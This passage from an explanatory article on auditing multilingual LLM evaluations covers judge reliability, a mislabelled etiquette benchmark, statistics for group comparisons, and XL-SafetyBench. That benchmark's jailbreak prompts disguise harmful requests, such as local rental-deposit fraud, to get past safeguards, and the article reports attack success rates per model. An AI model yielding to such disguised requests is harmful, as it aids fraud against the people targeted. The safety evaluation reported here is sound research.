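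LLM judges can score the same material differently depending on its language. *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) gave judges the same material in different languages and measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. GPT-4o, the most consistent judge, reached at most 0.54 on yes-or-no verdicts and 0.32 on grades. Newer judges may be more consistent, but that can't be assumed for a language in which they have not been checked.

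Consistency across languages doesn't show that a judge is accurate. *When Languages Disagree* (2026) points out that a judge can be wrong in the same way in every language. Its basic judge was less accurate on the dataset where it was more consistent. It was right 56 percent of the time on that dataset, with a kappa of 0.55, and 63 percent of the time on another, with a kappa of 0.20.

Researchers often check judges where errors are least likely. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* reviewed 33 papers, 23 of which compared the judge with people or reference labels in at least one language. One study used a judge to score dialogue in five languages but compared its scores with human ratings only in English. The survey also cites evidence that GPT-4 tended to give high scores when people disagreed, especially in languages with less training text. That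 error would make badly served communities look well served, as in the Telugu case. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026) recommends that auditors validate both the judge and its prompt in each language.

### A "neutral" label that meant "irrelevant"

NormAd-ETI tests whether models can judge everyday behaviour by local standards. It has 2,615 short stories about etiquette in 75 countries, and the model classifies a character's action in each story as acceptable, unacceptable or neither. The prompt includes a specific rule, a country with a general value, or only a country.

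Singh, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *When "Neutral" Means Irrelevant*, audited the test with seven models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Average accuracy fell from 78 percent when the prompt gave the rule to 55 percent when it gave only the country. On the 797 stories labelled "neutral", accuracy fell from 47 to 5 percent. One possible interpretation is that models judge too readily when the right answer is that a custom leaves people free to choose.

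But here "neutral" means that the story was paired with an irrelevant rule from another culture. One story is about greeting and thanking a host, while its rule is about dressing neatly. When the prompt names only a country, the model doesn't see the rule, so it can't tell that the rule is irrelevant. The country is also unrelated to the story. The story about the host was written for Austria, but the prompt names Peru.

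Singh and colleagues then asked separately whether the rule applies and whether the action follows it. They scored both with Youden's J, which is 0 at chance and 1 when every answer is right. When the prompt gave only a country, the first score fell from 0.63 to 0.05 and the second from 0.88 to 0.53. The combined score had hidden that the models could still often judge correctly whether an action followed local etiquette.

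The "neutral" label can also distort comparisons between countries. Given only a country, the models were right on about 86 percent of "acceptable" stories, 66 percent of "unacceptable" ones and 5 percent of "neutral" ones. If 20 percent of one country's stories and 40 percent of another's were "neutral", with the rest split evenly between the other two labels, the first country would score 62 percent and the second 48, even with the same accuracy on each label in both countries. Singh and colleagues avoid this by giving each label equal weight when they compare regions.

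*Fluent but Foreign*, the study of Indian models, also used NormAd. Sarvam-M's poor result on Indian etiquette may therefore partly reflect how often it answered "neither".

Asking two questions worked better for some models than for others. The five small models answered "does not apply" much more often when the action broke the rule than when it followed the rule, by an average of 38 percentage points with the rule in view. They apparently used "does not apply" to mean "wrong". The two stronger models did not do this. Singh and colleagues recommend publishing the gap between these two rates alongside the two scores.

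### Attacks that failed because the model was lost

*XL-SafetyBench* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found a similar ambiguity in safety scores. It tested ten leading models in ten countries, using each country's main language, and 27 models built for nine of those countries. For each country, it used 450 jailbreak prompts, which disguise a harmful request to get past a model's safeguards. Many involve local matters, such as fraud with South Korea's large rental deposits.

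A failed attack can mean that the model recognised the request and refused, or that it replied with something irrelevant or incoherent. Choi and colleagues count the two separately. The table gives the percentage of each outcome for four local models:

| Model | Attack succeeded | Irrelevant or incoherent reply | Proper refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| CroissantLLM (France) | 8.0 | 62.9 | 29.1 |
| Param2-17B (India) | 24.2 | 72.7 | 3.1 |
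| Sarvam-105B (India) | 34.7 | 1.6 | 63.7 |
| EXAONE-236B (South Korea) | 45.6 | 3.6 | 50.8 |

Attacks succeeded less often against Param2 than against Sarvam-105B, but Param2 properly refused only 3 percent of them, while Sarvam-105B refused 64 percent. Param2's apparent safety could disappear if its developers taught it to follow long prompts.

Across the 27 local models, attack success and incoherent replies had a correlation of −0.81. As Choi and colleagues acknowledge, this is partly because a reply cannot count as both a success and incoherent. If every model properly refused 30 percent of attacks, the other 70 percent would be split between successes and incoherent replies, and the correlation would be exactly −1. The results for individual models are more convincing. Of the seven local models with attack success below 35 percent, four gave more incoherent replies than refusals. The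 leading models almost never replied incoherently.

The same project tests cultural awareness with 100 everyday requests per country, each containing a local taboo as a minor detail. In one, a user in Türkiye plans to throw away bread, which many people there consider disrespectful. The ten leading models identified 83 percent of the taboos in short questions about them, but only 50 percent when they appeared in a longer request.

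Leading models detected 70 percent of the taboos in the American requests and 38 percent in the Indian ones. The models may be worse at detecting Indian taboos, but the two sets have no requests in common, so the Indian requests may simply be harder. The language of the prompt explains little of the difference, since in a separate comparison English prompts improved the results for India, Japan, South Korea and Türkiye by only 1 to 4 points.

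### Averages and the people they hide

Claude Opus 4.6 let through 5.9 percent of the attacks on average, but the rate was 21.1 percent in the United Arab Emirates and at most 7.1 percent in every other country. The average alone doesn't show this gap, so an audit should report the worst group's score next to it.

The lowest score in a comparison is partly due to chance. If a model's true rate were 70 percent in each of ten countries, and each were tested with 100 independent requests, the lowest measured score would be about 63 percent on average. Small groups come last especially often because their scores vary most. An auditor can test the lowest-scoring group again with new questions and report the second result.

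Averages also depend on how much weight each group gets. Gemini 3.1 Pro detected 81 percent of the taboos in the United Arab Emirates and 63 percent in India. With equal weights the average is 72 percent, which describes the typical country. Weighting by population describes the typical inhabitant instead, and gives about 63 percent because India has more than a hundred times as many people. A developer who cares about current users should weight each group by its number of users, and also check the scores of the smallest groups.

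A country's average rating can hide a group that rates a chatbot much lower than everyone else does. If 80 percent of a country's people rate a chatbot 6 and the other 20 percent rate it 3, the average is 5.4, which is higher than in a country where everybody rates it 5.2. Scales that work across countries may also fail across groups within a country, so *Testing for intersectional measurement invariance with the alignment method* tests a depression questionnaire across groups defined by several traits at once.

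Disagreement within a group needs its own measure, such as the share of people who found a reply hurtful. In *XL-SafetyBench*, the two native speakers for each country nearly always agreed on whether an item was valid, but agreed only moderately on how offensive a breach would be (a weighted kappa of 0.50). To check whether such differences are careless errors, auditors can ask the same people again a week later, and if each person gives the same answer as before, the disagreement is real.

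### Correcting for many comparisons

Comparing ten countries with one another takes 45 pairwise tests. Even if the model served all ten equally well, testing each pair at the usual 5 percent level would produce about two "significant" differences on average. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5 percent threshold by the number of tests. This makes even one false finding unlikely, but it also misses many real differences.

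Both Singh and colleagues and Dhar and colleagues use the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false findings among those reported. The auditor sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the kth of m with 0.05 × k / m. The auditor then finds the last p-value that is no greater than its limit, and reports it and all the smaller ones. Take five tests:

| p-value | Limit | Reported? |
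|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.01 | Yes |
| 0.012 | 0.02 | Yes |
| 0.028 | 0.03 | Yes |
| 0.045 | 0.04 | No |
| 0.300 | 0.05 | No |

The auditor would report four differences without a correction and only one with Bonferroni. Benjamini-Hochberg suits a broad search for problems that someone will investigate further. Bonferroni is better before a public claim that a model fails a particular community. Neither method helps if the auditor tries twenty criteria and counts only the tests for the one that showed a difference.

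### Comparisons that remain sound

An auditor can rank models within one community even without invariance between communities. The same people rate every model on the same scale, so a cautious marking style or an awkward translation affects all the models' scores. Pawar and colleagues use their conversational style scores only to compare models within a community.

Auditors can then compare each community's model rankings, which do not require a common scale. In *XL-SafetyBench*, either Gemini 3.1 Pro or a Claude model was best at noticing taboos in each of the ten countries, sometimes in a tie. Grok 4.20, Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3 ranked in the bottom three in every country. This agreement is more trustworthy than the score gap between the United States and India.

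A ranking can still be unfair if the test favours one of the models. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the requests that contain taboos, which may have helped it. Choi and colleagues also kept only attacks that had worked on older models from OpenAI or Google, which may have made newer models from those companies look weaker. Models with similar scores may change order by chance, a problem that Nguyen and Ahmad address with their noise-to-signal ratio.

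Changes over time within one community are also fairly safe to compare, as long as the questions and the mix of raters stay the same. Direct choices between two replies are fairly safe to compare too, because a person can prefer one without using a scale. If the ratings in the opening case follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen human reply would beat a randomly chosen chatbot reply about 76 percent of the time in both communities.

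That figure does not show how much the difference matters to people. In A, the losing reply might be slightly stiff, and in B it might be hurtful. An auditor could ask people in both communities whether they would rather have received the chatbot's reply or none. Politeness may influence the answers, but people in both communities can picture getting no reply more easily than they can picture a 4 out of 7.
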